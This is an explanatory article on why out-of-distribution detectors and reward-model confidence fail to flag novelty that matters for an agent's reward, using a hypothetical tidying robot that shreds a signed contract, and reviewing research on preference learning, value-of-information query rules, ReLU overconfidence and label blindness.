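# Why out-of-distribution detectors miss novelty that matters for reward

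## What must an agent notice before it asks about reward?

An artificial agent that acts on people's behalf needs some measure of which results they want. For most everyday tasks, nobody can write that measure as a formula, so engineers train a neural network to predict it from human judgements. This network, the reward model, scores how good a state of the world or a piece of output is. Its scores are most trustworthy in situations like those that people judged during training, and may be badly wrong elsewhere. One obvious safeguard is to have the agent ask a person whenever it meets something new. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, describe the equivalent for self-driving cars, which should hand control to the driver when they detect objects or scenes absent from their training.

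The safeguard works only if the agent detects the novelty. Researchers study this task as out-of-distribution (OOD) detection. An input is in-distribution (ID) if it comes from the same distribution as the training data, and OOD otherwise. Deep networks often give confident answers to inputs unlike anything in their training data, and a detector built on such a network can miss those inputs. Most of the evidence comes from image classifiers. There is less direct evidence on reward models and on agents that decide when to ask, so claims about them are often inferences from the image results.

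Suppose a company trains a tidying robot in offices where every loose sheet of paper is waste, and the people who judge its work always prefer to see the sheet shredded. The robot then starts work in another office, where the carpet has a pattern it never met in training and the only copy of a signed contract lies among the crumpled drafts beside the bin. The carpet looks new but doesn't affect what the robot should do, whereas the robot should keep the contract even though it looks like any other sheet.

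### Learning reward from comparisons

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues developed a training method that developers of language models later adopted. They showed people pairs of video clips, one to two seconds long, of a simulated robot or an Atari game, and asked which clip was better. One network learned to predict the answers. A second network, the policy, chose the agent's actions and learned to maximise the reward the first predicted. The agent never had access to the task's true reward.

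The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model from 1952, connects the predicted rewards with people's choices. If r(A) and r(B) are the rewards predicted for two outcomes, then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

When two options have equal rewards, the predicted probability that a person chooses option A is one half. When A's reward is higher by 2, the probability is 88%. Training adjusts the network to make the choices people made as probable as possible. The predictions depend only on the difference between rewards, so adding the same constant to every reward doesn't change them.

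The formula that turns two reward scores into a predicted preference doesn't account for how much evidence supports either score. If a reward model scores "sheet shredded" 10 points above "sheet left on the desk", the predicted probability that a person prefers shredding is 99.995%. That holds for a draft like thousands in the training data, and also for a contract unlike any of them if the network gives it the same scores. *RewardUQ* (2026) compares methods for adding uncertainty estimates to reward models. Standard reward models return single values and leave out epistemic uncertainty, which is uncertainty about which model is right and which more training data would reduce. The methods in *RewardUQ* return an interval for each reward, and a prediction counts as confident when the two candidates' intervals do not overlap. *RewardUQ* counts "confident false" predictions, such as the one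 about the contract, separately because they mislead any system that relies on the intervals.

### When a question is worth asking

People can be asked about their preferences during training or during deployment. During training, the developers choose which comparisons to show them. Christiano and colleagues trained several reward models on resampled data and picked the pairs of clips on which the models disagreed most. They called this a crude approximation, found that it made results worse on some tasks, and named the expected value of the information as the better criterion. During deployment, the agent must decide in the middle of a task whether to act or to ask first. It makes this decision using a query trigger, a rule that computes a score and compares it with a threshold.

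Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, apply an old idea from decision theory to agents built on language models. The agent holds a set of hypotheses about what the user wants, with a probability for each. It calculates how well its best action would do on average now, and how well it would do on average if it chose its action after hearing the answer to a question. The difference is the value of the question, and the agent asks the question if that value exceeds the burden on the user of answering.

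A simple case reduces this to one line. Let p be the probability that the predicted best action is wrong, L the loss if it is wrong, and c the cost of a question whose answer settles the matter. Acting at once loses p × L on average, and asking loses c. So the agent should ask when

p × L > c

If the question takes one minute of somebody's time and the wrong action wastes 10,000 minutes, the robot should ask when its chance of error is above one in 10,000. If the wrong action wastes two minutes, the robot should ask only when it is more likely wrong than right.

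Classifiers that can decline to answer have followed the same logic, known as Chow's rule, since the 1950s. If the loss is 1 for an error and c for declining, the classifier declines when the probability of its top class is at most 1 − c. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the example of c = 0.2. The classifier then answers whenever that probability is above 0.8, so it makes no difference whether the true figure is 0.88 or 0.96.

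Many agents use a cruder trigger and ask whenever their confidence falls below a fixed level, which ignores how much is at stake. L. Dong and colleagues tested this by mixing a game of guessing animals, worth 1 point, with medical diagnosis, worth 10. With the same penalty per question, the chance of error that justifies asking is ten times smaller for the diagnosis, so no single confidence level fits both. With a penalty of 0.01 per question, their agent reached a utility of 14.14, against 11.49 for the best fixed level they could find.

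Reducing uncertainty is also a poor guide to which questions to ask. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* that a question can be highly informative about things that have no bearing on the task. *Active Reinforcement Learning* (2020) gives the example of states that the agent will pass through whatever it does. Learning their reward cannot change the plan, so it is not worth asking about. Likewise, the tidying robot does not need to ask whether its owner likes the new carpet.

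The agent can also act and let the user object. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues include this option in their rule, and they find that asking is often pointless when correcting the action afterwards takes little effort, but no correction is possible once the agent has shredded a contract.

### How false familiarity keeps the agent silent

The rule depends on p, which the robot can only estimate. If it takes its estimate from the reward model, a 10-point lead for shredding implies a chance of about 0.000045 that a person would prefer otherwise. Multiplied by a loss of 10,000, this gives an expected loss of 0.45. That is less than the loss from asking a question, so the robot shreds the contract.

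An OOD detector is supposed to flag the sheet as novel. The trigger can then replace the reward model's figure with a more cautious one, say one half, which raises the expected loss to 5,000, and the robot asks. If the detector mistakenly gives the sheet a low score, the estimate of p stays at 0.000045.

A larger loss L would not make the robot ask only about the sheets that matter, because it has no independent access to the loss either. If its designers raise L to 100,000 for all sheets of paper, the robot will ask about the contract and also about every crumpled draft, since both have the same scores. If L comes from the reward model, the problem is worse, because a reward model that rates the shredded contract as a good outcome assigns no special loss to shredding it. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues work under the same restriction, since their agent has no access to the true reward and uses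 a language model's scores instead.

In the full calculation, the estimated value of asking can be exactly zero, however large the true loss. This happens if shredding is the best action under every hypothesis the agent holds, because no answer would then change the agent's choice. The trigger in *Active Reward Learning from Online Preferences* (Myers, Bıyık and Sadigh, 2023) could fail this way. The robot learns a family of reward functions from its training tasks, keeps a probability for each, and asks a person to choose between two actions when the expected value of the answer exceeds a threshold. In a driving simulation, it scored higher with fewer questions than a trigger that fired whenever the predicted value of the best action was very uncertain. But the method assumes that the current task comes from the same family as the training tasks. If loose paper is always waste in that family,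 the robot would have no reason to ask about the contract. This is an inference from how the method works, and the driving experiments did not test it.

*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes ambiguity rejection from novelty rejection. Ambiguity rejection means declining to answer where the right label is unclear even with plenty of data, as with a page of notes that only half the staff would keep. Novelty rejection means declining where there was little or no training data. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) notes that Chow's rule gives the best possible decision when the class probabilities are known. They are not known for a kind of object absent from training.

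The same caution applies to recent successes of value-of-information agents. On a household planning task, Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' agent satisfied 56–59% of users' preferences, against 44% for a model trained to ask clarifying questions, and it asked roughly a fifth as many questions. This is good evidence that the rule works when a request is ambiguous and a language model can list the plausible readings. But if the list omits the reading that matters, the calculation gives the agent no reason to ask about it.

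### Kinds of shift, and two ways to grade a detector

*OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark for detectors, defines OOD more exactly. One distribution is OOD relative to another if nearly all of its input-label pairs fall where the other has almost none. For example, photographs of cars are OOD for an animal classifier. A detector computes an OOD score for each input and flags the input if the score reaches a threshold.

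Researchers distinguish covariate shift, where the inputs look different but the correct labels stay the same, from semantic shift, where new kinds of things appear for which no training label is correct. Blurring a photograph of a dog is an example of covariate shift. In *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, Wang, Vaze and Han (2024) define covariate shift as a change in the distribution of inputs while the probability of each label given the input stays fixed. They define semantic shift as a change in the labels given the inputs while the distribution of inputs stays fixed. Taken literally, this would make semantic shift undetectable from inputs alone, since the inputs would be statistically identical to those in training. Yang and colleagues use a less strict definition in their survey, in which new labels bring some change in the inputs with them. The contract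 barely fits this definition, because it differs from a draft only by a signature and some wording.

Researchers disagree about whether a detector should react to covariate shift. Yang, Zhou and Liu (2022), in *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection*, argue that it should tolerate the blur and flag only new kinds of things, because the point of machine learning is to generalise beyond the training data. However, *DisCoPatch* (2025) includes corrupted versions of the training categories among the inputs to detect. In the wider usage, which counts both kinds of shift as OOD, the carpet and the contract are both out-of-distribution for the robot.

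OOD inputs also differ in how far they lie from the training data. For a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures of ten kinds of animals and vehicles, Zhang and colleagues count pictures of other objects, such as bottles and apples, as near OOD, and handwritten digits and plain textures as far OOD. ImageNet's thousand categories are too varied for such a judgement, so for ImageNet they sorted the OOD test sets by how hard they were to detect. "Near" there partly means "hard to detect", so it is unsurprising that detectors do worse on near inputs.

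Two measures of detector quality recur in this research, and an invented example shows how they work. Twenty ordinary office objects have OOD scores that are the whole numbers from 1 to 20, one each. Four new things are also scored: the contract at 6.5, a paper coaster at 18.5, a beanbag chair at 25 and the carpet at 30.

- AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen OOD input scores higher than a randomly chosen ID input. The contract outscores 6 of the ordinary objects, the coaster 18, and the chair and carpet all 20. That makes 64 of 80 pairs, so the AUROC is 0.80. Chance would give 0.5.
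- FPR@95 is the share of OOD inputs that the detector accepts as ID when its threshold accepts 95% of ID inputs. Accepting 19 of the 20 ordinary objects puts the threshold just above 19. The contract and the coaster pass, so FPR@95 is 50%.

This version of FPR@95 follows *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (Liang, Li and Srikant, 2017). Zhang and colleagues reverse this and report the share of ID inputs flagged when the detector catches 95% of OOD inputs. In the example, catching all four new things means also flagging 14 of the 20 ordinary ones, or 70%. The AUROC is the same under either convention.

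A detector with a high AUROC can still miss many OOD inputs. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) rate an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.90 as "good" on a rough scale that they call debatable. In one of Liang and colleagues' tests, a detector with an AUROC of 0.95 still missed about a third of the OOD images. AUROC and FPR@95 also ignore how much a miss matters, which is a problem for an agent that must decide when to ask. Swapping the scores of the contract and the carpet would make the robot ask about the contract and ignore the carpet, but it would change neither measure.

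### New in appearance, new for the reward

The agent needs to detect reward-relevant novelty, meaning something that was absent or constant in training and that changes which action is best. Something can look new or familiar whether or not it changes the best action.

| | Best action stays the same | Best action changes |
|---|---|---|
| **Looks new** | The new carpet. The robot asks, and wastes a minute of somebody's time. | Smoke in the corridor. The robot asks, and somebody raises the alarm. |
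| **Looks familiar** | Another crumpled draft. The robot shreds it without asking, rightly. | The signed contract. The robot shreds it without asking. |

Semantic shift can occur without reward-relevant novelty, and vice versa. A beanbag chair may belong to no category in a tidying robot's training data, but the robot should still leave it alone, as it does every other chair. If the office fills with smoke, the robot should stop tidying, even though a classifier of office furniture should carry on. The classifier faces only covariate shift, because a desk seen through smoke is still a desk, just as a blurry dog is still a dog.

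Semantic shift also depends on which labels someone chose. The contract is not a semantic shift for a classifier whose only label is "paper", because that label is correct, but it is for a classifier with the labels "draft", "envelope" and "newspaper", because none of them fits. Neither set of labels determines whether the agent should shred the contract.

Training data cannot show whether the robot should shred loose paper or shred waste, because all the loose paper in training was waste and both goals earned the same reward. Researchers have tested the same confusion in the video game CoinRun, where the coin was always at the far end of the level during training. Somebody has to tell the robot when the two goals require different actions. The robot will ask only if its OOD detector gives a high score to a sheet with the same size, colour and creases as thousands of earlier sheets.

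## Why are networks confident about inputs far from their training data?

The signed contract is hard to detect because it closely resembles the training data. An input that resembles nothing in training can also be hard to detect, because ReLU networks, a large family, can become more confident as an input moves away from the data. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that confidence approaches 100% in almost every direction as the input moves farther away.

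### The theorem step by step

The theorem covers networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs). A ReLU computes a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant, then outputs the result if it is positive and zero otherwise.

1. Fix which units are on and which are off. The units that are off contribute nothing and the others pass on their sums unchanged, so the whole network reduces to multiplying the input by one matrix and adding one vector. Mathematicians call such a function affine. Each pattern of on and off units holds in a flat-sided region of the input space, and there are finitely many regions.
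2. Take an input x and multiply it by a growing number t. The points tx form a ray from the origin. The regions are convex, meaning that a straight line between two points of a region stays inside it, so a ray that has left a region cannot return to it. With finitely many regions to cross, the ray must eventually enter one that it never leaves.
3. In that last region, every logit (the raw score the network gives to a class) has the form at + b. The gap between two logits is then also a straight line in t, and it grows without limit unless the two slopes are equal.
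4. The softmax function converts logits into probabilities. The top class gets the probability 1 / (1 + Σ e^(−gap)), where the sum runs over its leads over each of the other classes. As the gaps grow, every term in the sum shrinks towards zero and the probability tends to 1.

Suppose there are two classes and the gap between their logits is 0.5t. At t = 2 the gap is 1 and the confidence is 0.73. At t = 10 the gap is 5 and the confidence is 0.993. This calculation doesn't take into account how much training data is near the input.

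The theorem allows convolutions, skip connections and pooling, as long as the activations are piecewise linear and the output layer is linear. It also requires that no two classes have identical weights in any region, since the gap between their outputs would then stay fixed. Hein and colleagues can hardly imagine a normally trained network breaking this condition. The theorem holds for "almost any" direction rather than every direction because two classes can tie exactly along a few rays, which take up no volume.

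Temperature scaling, a common correction for overconfidence, divides all the logits by a constant, so the network still becomes overconfident, but farther from the training data. Dividing by 10 turns the gap of 0.5t into 0.05t, which reaches 5 at t = 100 instead of t = 10. Some other classifiers, such as radial basis function networks, don't have this problem. Each unit in such a network responds to how close the input is to one training example. Hein and colleagues prove that far from all the examples these responses fade and every class gets nearly the same probability.

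### The same argument for a reward model

Hein and colleagues studied classifiers, so applying their theorem to reward models is an inference. A reward model has a single output, the reward r. If the model is a ReLU network, the first two steps of the proof apply unchanged, and far out along a ray the reward is r(tx) = at + b. The difference in reward between this distant outcome and a familiar outcome B is at + b − r(B), which grows linearly in size unless a is zero. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the predicted probability that a person prefers the distant outcome therefore tends to 1 if a is positive and to 0 if a is negative.

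When the difference is 0.5t, the preference is 0.73 at t = 2 and 0.993 at t = 10, as in the classifier. At t = 20 the difference is 10 points, and the tidying robot didn't ask about the contract because of a difference of that size.

Experiments on other networks with a single numerical output support this inference. Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025), in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, trained small ReLU networks on points from a sine wave, a straight line and a parabola. Outside the training range, the networks typically continued the trend they had fitted at its edge. The tidying robot's reward model might be trained on offices with up to 50 loose sheets, where people always preferred the robot to clear more paper. If the model continues that trend, it will assign an enormous reward to clearing an archive room with 5,000 sheets.

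### Confidence on noise in 2018

Hein and colleagues also measured the confidence of ordinary classifiers of the time. They made noise images by scrambling the pixels of training images or drawing pixels at random, then blurred the result. In a separate test, they multiplied random images by a growing factor until the network was 99.9% confident.

| Training images | Mean confidence on own test images | Mean confidence on noise | Noise accepted as ID (FPR@95) | Median factor for 99.9% confidence |
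|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 99.1% | 46.3% | 0% | 1.5 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 98.0% | 72.0% | 32.5% | 28.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 94.9% | 82.5% | 81.8% | 8.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | 75.1% | 61.4% | 92.8% | 9.9 |

All four networks were less confident about noise than about their own test images. On digits, the drop was large enough for the detector to catch nearly all the noise. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the confidences for noise and test images overlapped so much that the detector missed most of the noise. The CIFAR-10 network also gave images of house numbers an average confidence of 80.0%, although none of its ten classes fits them.

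The last column confirms the theorem, but the theorem requires inputs that can grow forever, and pixel values must stay between black and white. Multiplying an image by 8 gives values outside that range, so Hein and colleagues clipped the enlarged noise back to legal values. Between 98.7% and 99.9% of the clipped images still got a confidence above 95%, so legal images can produce the same failure, although the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

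Other inputs have no such natural bounds. A robot may receive weights, distances or counts far beyond any in its training data, and the theorem applies most directly to these cases.

### Networks that normalise their features

Many current networks fall outside the theorem because they contain layer normalisation, which subtracts the mean of a layer's numbers and divides by their spread. However large the input, the resulting numbers have the same overall size, so everything computed from them stays bounded. Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2024) point out in *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* that the confidence of such networks cannot tend to 100% as inputs get farther from the training data. Batch normalisation does not prevent such confidence, because it keeps the logits bounded only on the training data, and a distant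 input can still produce huge ones.

Ziomek and colleagues used a theory of infinitely wide networks to prove that a single layer normalisation anywhere in a fully connected network keeps the trained network's expected output within a bound set by the training data. Without layer normalisation, some training sets lead to outputs that grow without limit.

Ziomek and colleagues then tested finite networks on a table of protein measurements. They trained the networks on proteins with a surface area below 20,000 square ångströms and had them predict a structural property of larger ones. Networks with layer normalisation explained about 50% of the variation among the larger proteins, compared with 31% for the network without it. All the networks explained 58% to 60% of the variation among smaller proteins. They caution that a bounded prediction can still be wrong, for example when the true trend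 continues but the network's predictions level off.

Transformer language models, and reward models built from them, usually normalise their features just before the output layer. This bounds their rewards, but the rewards can still be large enough to push a preference probability close to 0 or 1. Plain layer normalisation gives a vector of 4,096 features a length of 64. If the output weights have length 1, the reward can lie anywhere between −64 and 64, a range easily wide enough for the 10-point lead in the contract example.

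The theorem also doesn't cover smooth activation functions such as GELU, which many transformers use. In *Exactness at Inference*, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) measured a GELU network and found that its output diverged in both directions, even though a single GELU unit grows in one direction and flattens to zero in the other. Replacing ReLU with a smoother function therefore doesn't remove the need for normalisation.

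These recent tests used small networks and simple prediction tasks. Neither Ziomek and colleagues nor Rocha and colleagues tested a large reward model trained on human comparisons.

### Predictions that drift back to the average

There is also evidence that networks often become less confident on unfamiliar inputs. *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) found that as inputs become less like the training data, predictions often move towards a constant, which is close to the best prediction possible without using the input. This is 10% for each class if a classifier was trained on ten equally common classes, and the average of the training labels if a network was trained to predict a number by minimising squared error.

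They tested this on eight datasets, including Amazon reviews and photographs of objects, faces and skin lesions. The shifts included added blur, sketches of familiar objects, and reviews by different customers. They used convolutional networks for images and a transformer for text, with three training objectives. To measure how far a test set had shifted, they trained a separate, simple classifier to distinguish its inputs from the training inputs. The more easily it could do so, the closer the original network's predictions tended to be to the constant.

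Kang and colleagues trace this to the network's features. A trained layer responds strongly to the few directions in which training inputs vary. Unfamiliar inputs produce features that lie partly outside those directions, so the signal shrinks from layer to layer until the output depends mostly on the biases, the constants each layer adds regardless of the input. When Kang and colleagues set the signal in a late layer to zero, the remaining biases produced nearly the best guess possible without using the input. They saw similar trends in networks with batch normalisation, layer normalisation or neither.

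This is consistent with the theorem because the two results concern different kinds of distance. Kang and colleagues blurred, rotated or redrew inputs that stayed within a normal range, and their mathematical analysis assumes inputs of bounded length. Hein and colleagues pushed inputs outwards without limit. Ziomek and colleagues partly reconcile the two results. Their theory suggests that when inputs have very many dimensions, a ReLU network's output is roughly constant over a wide region of moderately sized inputs, many of which are OOD. The same network could revert to the average in that region and still diverge much farther out.

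Reversion also has exceptions. When Kang and colleagues altered handwritten digits to mislead a classifier, its predictions moved away from the constant. In another network, which estimated people's ages from photographs of their faces, blurring the photographs moved predictions towards the average, but adding random specks raised them. Kang and colleagues suggest that the network had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles. A reward model could fail in the same way if a new carpet had a pattern that resembled crumbs, though these experiments didn't test that.

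The evidence is also limited because, despite the number of datasets, all the experiments concern covariate shift, where the training labels still apply. They don't show what happens when a new kind of thing arrives, as the contract did in the tidying robot's office. For the Amazon reviews, Kang and colleagues strengthened the shift by keeping only misclassified reviews. This probably favours reversion, since classifiers tend to be less confident where they are wrong.

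### An average reward for a strange state

Kang and colleagues show that reversion can make an agent safer. Their agent looked at a CIFAR-10 image and either named its class or abstained. It earned 1 point for the right class, lost 4 for a wrong one and got 0 for abstaining. A network predicted the reward of every option, and the agent chose the option with the highest prediction. Any fixed class is wrong nine times in ten, so the average reward for naming it is 0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 4 = −3.5. As Kang and colleagues added noise to the images, the predictions moved towards these averages and the agent abstained more often. A standard classifier with the same options almost never abstained, because abstaining was never the right label in its training data.

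The agent became cautious because the risky options had a bad average reward in training. But people approved every time the tidying robot shredded a loose sheet, so its average reward for shredding is as high as possible. If its predictions reverted to that average when it met a strange sheet, it would shred the sheet. This is an inference from Kang and colleagues' results, but it follows directly from the definition of the constant. Reversion leads to whatever action was best on average in training, which is a cautious action only if the developers set up the training that way.

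For a reward model trained on comparisons, the best constant guess gives every outcome the same reward. Two strange outcomes would then get equal scores and a predicted preference of one half, which should make an agent ask. But the agent will often compare a strange outcome with a familiar one. If the strange outcome gets a middling reward and the familiar one scores 4 points lower, the Bradley-Terry formula gives a 98% preference for the strange outcome, even though the network has learned nothing about it. The preference comes entirely from the familiar outcome's low score.

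An average predicted reward is also harder for people to notice than an extreme one. If rewards in training ran from −5 to 5, a simple range check would flag a prediction of 5,000, but it would pass a prediction of 0 for a corridor full of smoke, because thousands of ordinary states have the same score.

### Two guarantees against unbounded confidence

Hein and colleagues first tried to solve the problem through training. They added noise images to the training data, searched near each one for the variant the network classified most confidently, and trained the network to be unsure about it. The CIFAR-10 network's average confidence on noise fell from 82.5% to 10%, which is chance for ten classes. But multiplying random images by about 45, which moves them farther from the training data, still made the network 99.9% confident. Its average confidence on CIFAR-100 images, which are nearer to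 the training data, stayed at 76.4%.

Rashid and colleagues change the network's output instead. They add a "none of these" class and calculate its logit from the squares of the features, with positive weights. Along a ray in a ReLU network, the ordinary logits grow in proportion to t and the extra one in proportion to t², so the extra logit eventually becomes the largest in almost every direction, though this can happen far along the ray. If the two ordinary logits are 0.5t and 0, and the extra one is 0.01t², the extra one is the largest only beyond t = 50. At t = 20, the network is still 99.7% confident in an ordinary class.

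Standard networks accepted between 99.4% and 100% of random noise multiplied by 10,000 as ID (FPR@95). The network with the extra class accepted none. Rashid and colleagues had also trained the extra class on 300,000 unrelated images, which helped with more realistic inputs. A CIFAR-10 network with the extra class accepted an average of 6.0% of OOD images across six test sets, compared with 51.1% for the standard network. A CIFAR-100 network with the extra class accepted 25.9%.

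Two rival methods in the same tests show that doing well on inputs far from the data does not guarantee doing well on realistic images, or vice versa. A method that fits bell-shaped clusters to the features rejected all the far-away noise, but on CIFAR-10 it accepted 38.0% of the realistic OOD images. Outlier Exposure, which trains a network to be unsure about a collection of unrelated images, accepted only 11.7% of the realistic images but 100% of the far-away noise.

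In networks where layer normalisation bounds the features, the extra class isn't guaranteed to flag distant inputs. The squares of the features are also bounded, so the extra class may not have the highest logit far from the training data. The bound does remove the need for protection from infinite logits.

Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, keep the classes as they are and change how the network treats its final weights. Ordinary training settles on a single set of weights. A Bayesian treatment keeps a probability distribution over the sets that fit the data reasonably well, and averages their predictions. Kristiadi and colleagues do this for the last layer only, using a bell-shaped distribution centred on the trained weights. For two classes, if the logit has mean m and variance v under this distribution, the averaged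 confidence is approximately that of an ordinary network with the logit

z = m / √(1 + πv/8)

Far from the data, m grows in proportion to t. The standard deviation √v does too, because the different sets of weights imply different slopes, so z levels off. In the earlier example, m is 0.5t. If the standard deviation is also 0.5t, the confidence is 0.70 at t = 2 and 0.82 at t = 10, and it approaches about 0.83 as t grows.

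The ceiling depends on how wide the distribution is. With a standard deviation of 0.01t, z levels off near 80, which gives a confidence indistinguishable from 1. Developers can lower the ceiling by widening the distribution, but this also lowers confidence on familiar inputs. In a two-class CIFAR-10 task, the Bayesian treatment cut average confidence on random noise multiplied by 100 from 98.9% to 50.6%, almost exactly chance. It also cut confidence on ordinary test images from 96.3% to 76.4%, although the predicted classes stayed the same. Kristiadi and colleagues had used random noise to help choose the width, so testing on multiplied random noise favoured their method.

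The proof covers only two classes. With more classes, the results were usually good but uneven. Confidence on noise multiplied by 2,000 fell from 98.7% to 17.4% in the CIFAR-10 network but stayed at 99.9% in the network trained on digits.

The two-class proof fits reward models well because, when the last layer is linear, the Bradley-Terry formula is a two-class classifier applied to the difference between two outcomes' features. The same ceiling should therefore apply to predicted preferences, though this too is an inference. With a ceiling of about 0.83, the robot's estimated chance of error could never fall below about 0.17. If a mistake wasted 10,000 minutes, the robot would always spend one minute asking, including about every crumpled draft, unless the distribution is narrow enough to let confidence rise on familiar sheets.

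Distance from the training data is also an imperfect guide to whether an agent needs help. Rocha and colleagues built a task from an exact mathematical law and tested models far outside the training range. A model that had recovered the law could answer 56.3% of these distant questions from the training data alone. Distance-based uncertainty measures rated those questions as the most uncertain, so an agent relying on them would have asked for help with questions it could have answered itself. Groups of ordinary networks answered the same questions wrongly with high confidence.

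Neither guarantee helps with the contract, because both take effect only when a new input's features are unusually large or point in an unusual direction. On images of house numbers, which are nearer to CIFAR-10 than enlarged noise is, Kristiadi and colleagues' method raised the AUROC only from 0.958 to 0.964. If the network gives the contract almost the same features as a crumpled draft, the extra class gets almost the same logit for both sheets, and the Bayesian treatment gives both almost the same uncertainty.

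## Why can something new look familiar inside the network?

A network can compute almost the same features for the contract and a crumpled draft. Features are the numbers in its late layers that it uses to compute its output. Most detectors compute their OOD scores from these features, so they also miss whatever the features leave out.

### Equal features give equal scores

The network represents an input x as features z(x). If a detector uses only these features, its score is S(x) = g(z(x)) for some function g. When z(contract) = z(draft), the two sheets get the same score whatever g is, because g receives the same input both times.

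The formula could be the maximum softmax probability (MSP), which is the probability a classifier gives its top class. It could also be the distance to the nearest training features, the output of a second neural network, or the disagreement among several reward predictors that share the features.

Suppose the tidying robot's network represents each object with two features, one for how much it resembles paper and one for how loosely it lies. A typical draft has the features (6, 4). A signature changes neither feature, so the contract is also (6, 4). If shredding's lead over leaving the sheet is the sum of the two features, shredding leads by 10 points for both sheets. If the average training sheet is (6, 3), both sheets are at a distance of 1 from it. Wherever the designers set the threshold, the robot will ask about both sheets or neither.

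If the contract's features are (6.1, 4), a detector could in principle separate the two sheets. But if the first feature ranges from 5 to 7 across ordinary drafts, a rule strict enough to flag 6.1 will also flag many of them.

If the features of a group of new inputs have the same distribution as the features of in-distribution inputs, every score computed from those features has an AUROC of 0.5. A threshold that accepts 95% of in-distribution inputs also accepts 95% of the new ones.

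The proof doesn't cover detectors that use the image itself or the network's earlier layers, as some remedies do. It also doesn't cover cases where the features encode the signature but the score doesn't use it, which is a fault in the score.

### Label blindness

Training shapes features to suit a task, and the task may not require the network to distinguish a contract from a draft. *Can We Ignore Labels in Out-of-Distribution Detection?* (Yang, Yu and Desell, 2025) proves a theorem about this for networks trained without labels. Developers train these networks on a practice task built from the images alone. One common task is to predict how far an image has been rotated. Another, called SimCLR, is to match two altered copies of the same image. A detector then flags images whose features lie far from those of the training images.

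The theorem uses mutual information, I(a; b), which measures how much knowing a reduces uncertainty about b, in bits. It is zero exactly when a and b are independent.

1. The input x has two independent parts, x₁ and x₂. The practice task y₁ depends only on x₁. The labels that separate ID from OOD depend only on x₂.
2. Training finds features z that keep everything in x that helps with y₁, and among such features it minimises the loss L = I(x; z) − β I(z; y₁). The first term is a charge for every bit the features hold about the input. The second is a credit for every bit that helps with the task, and β sets the size of the credit.
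3. All features that are sufficient for the task earn the same credit, so the smallest charge wins. Any information about x₂ would raise the charge and earn nothing. Therefore I(x₂; z) = 0.
4. Choosing the training images by their labels doesn't change this, because selecting on x₂ leaves the distribution of x₁ as it was.

Suppose the task is to identify which of four equally likely rotations someone applied to a photograph of a face, and β is 2. The answer holds 2 bits, so features that contain only the answer have a loss of 2 − 2 × 2 = −2. If the features also contain one bit about the person's expression, the loss rises to 3 − 2 × 2 = −1. Training therefore favours the features without the expression, and a detector built on them cannot detect a new expression.

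Yang and colleagues call this strict label blindness. In the approximate version, the features hold a little information about the labels, and Fano's inequality limits how useful it can be. If a detector guesses a label y with K possible values from the features z, and e is its probability of error, then

H(e) + e × log₂(K − 1) ≥ H(y) − I(z; y)

Here H(y) is the uncertainty about the label before seeing the features, and H(e) is the uncertainty about whether the guess is wrong, both in bits. When the label is either ID or OOD and the two are equally common, the bound becomes H(e) ≥ 1 − I(z; y). With no information about the label, the detector is wrong half the time. With 0.1 bits it is wrong at least 32% of the time, and with 0.5 bits at least 11%.

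To test for label blindness, Yang and colleagues trained networks on three quarters of the classes in a dataset and used the remaining quarter as OOD data. They call this adjacent OOD detection because the new images can overlap heavily with the training images. For example, the same face may appear in both groups with different expressions. They repeated each test with three random splits, and also tested one of the unlabelled detectors on CIFAR-10 images, which look nothing like the training data.

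| Training images | New classes, trained with labels (MSP) | New classes, trained without labels (SimCLR) | CIFAR-10 images, trained without labels (SimCLR) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facial expressions | 0.708 | 0.520 | 0.997 |
| Car models | 0.692 | 0.525 | 0.981 |
| Dishes of food | 0.788 | 0.611 | 0.998 |

The figures are AUROCs, and the SimCLR detector measures distance to the nearest training features. On faces and cars, the detector is close to chance at spotting new classes, although it spots CIFAR-10 images almost perfectly. It accepted 95.0% of the faces with new expressions but only 0.1% of the CIFAR-10 images. The 95.0% rate is what would be expected under the same-features argument for a detector with no information. A developer who tested the detector only on images from other datasets would have concluded that it worked very well.

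The practice task is sometimes related to the labels. When Yang and colleagues split CIFAR-10 into old and new classes, the SimCLR detector reached an AUROC of 0.776, compared with 0.853 for the network trained with labels. They attribute the SimCLR result to the classes looking different from one another, so features that help match altered copies of a picture also help separate aeroplanes from dogs.

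CLIPN, a detector built on a network trained on captioned pictures, showed a similar pattern. Its three scoring methods had AUROCs of 0.65 to 0.81 on cars, where the captions often named the make and model, but 0.44 to 0.59 on faces. Many training pictures with "angry" in the caption contained no human face, including one that showed a fist.

Training with labels helped, but the network trained on labelled expressions still accepted 88.2% of the faces with new expressions. The theorem covers only training without labels, so it doesn't explain this failure. It also doesn't apply directly to a reward model, because the human comparisons the model learns from serve as labels.

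### Domain feature collapse

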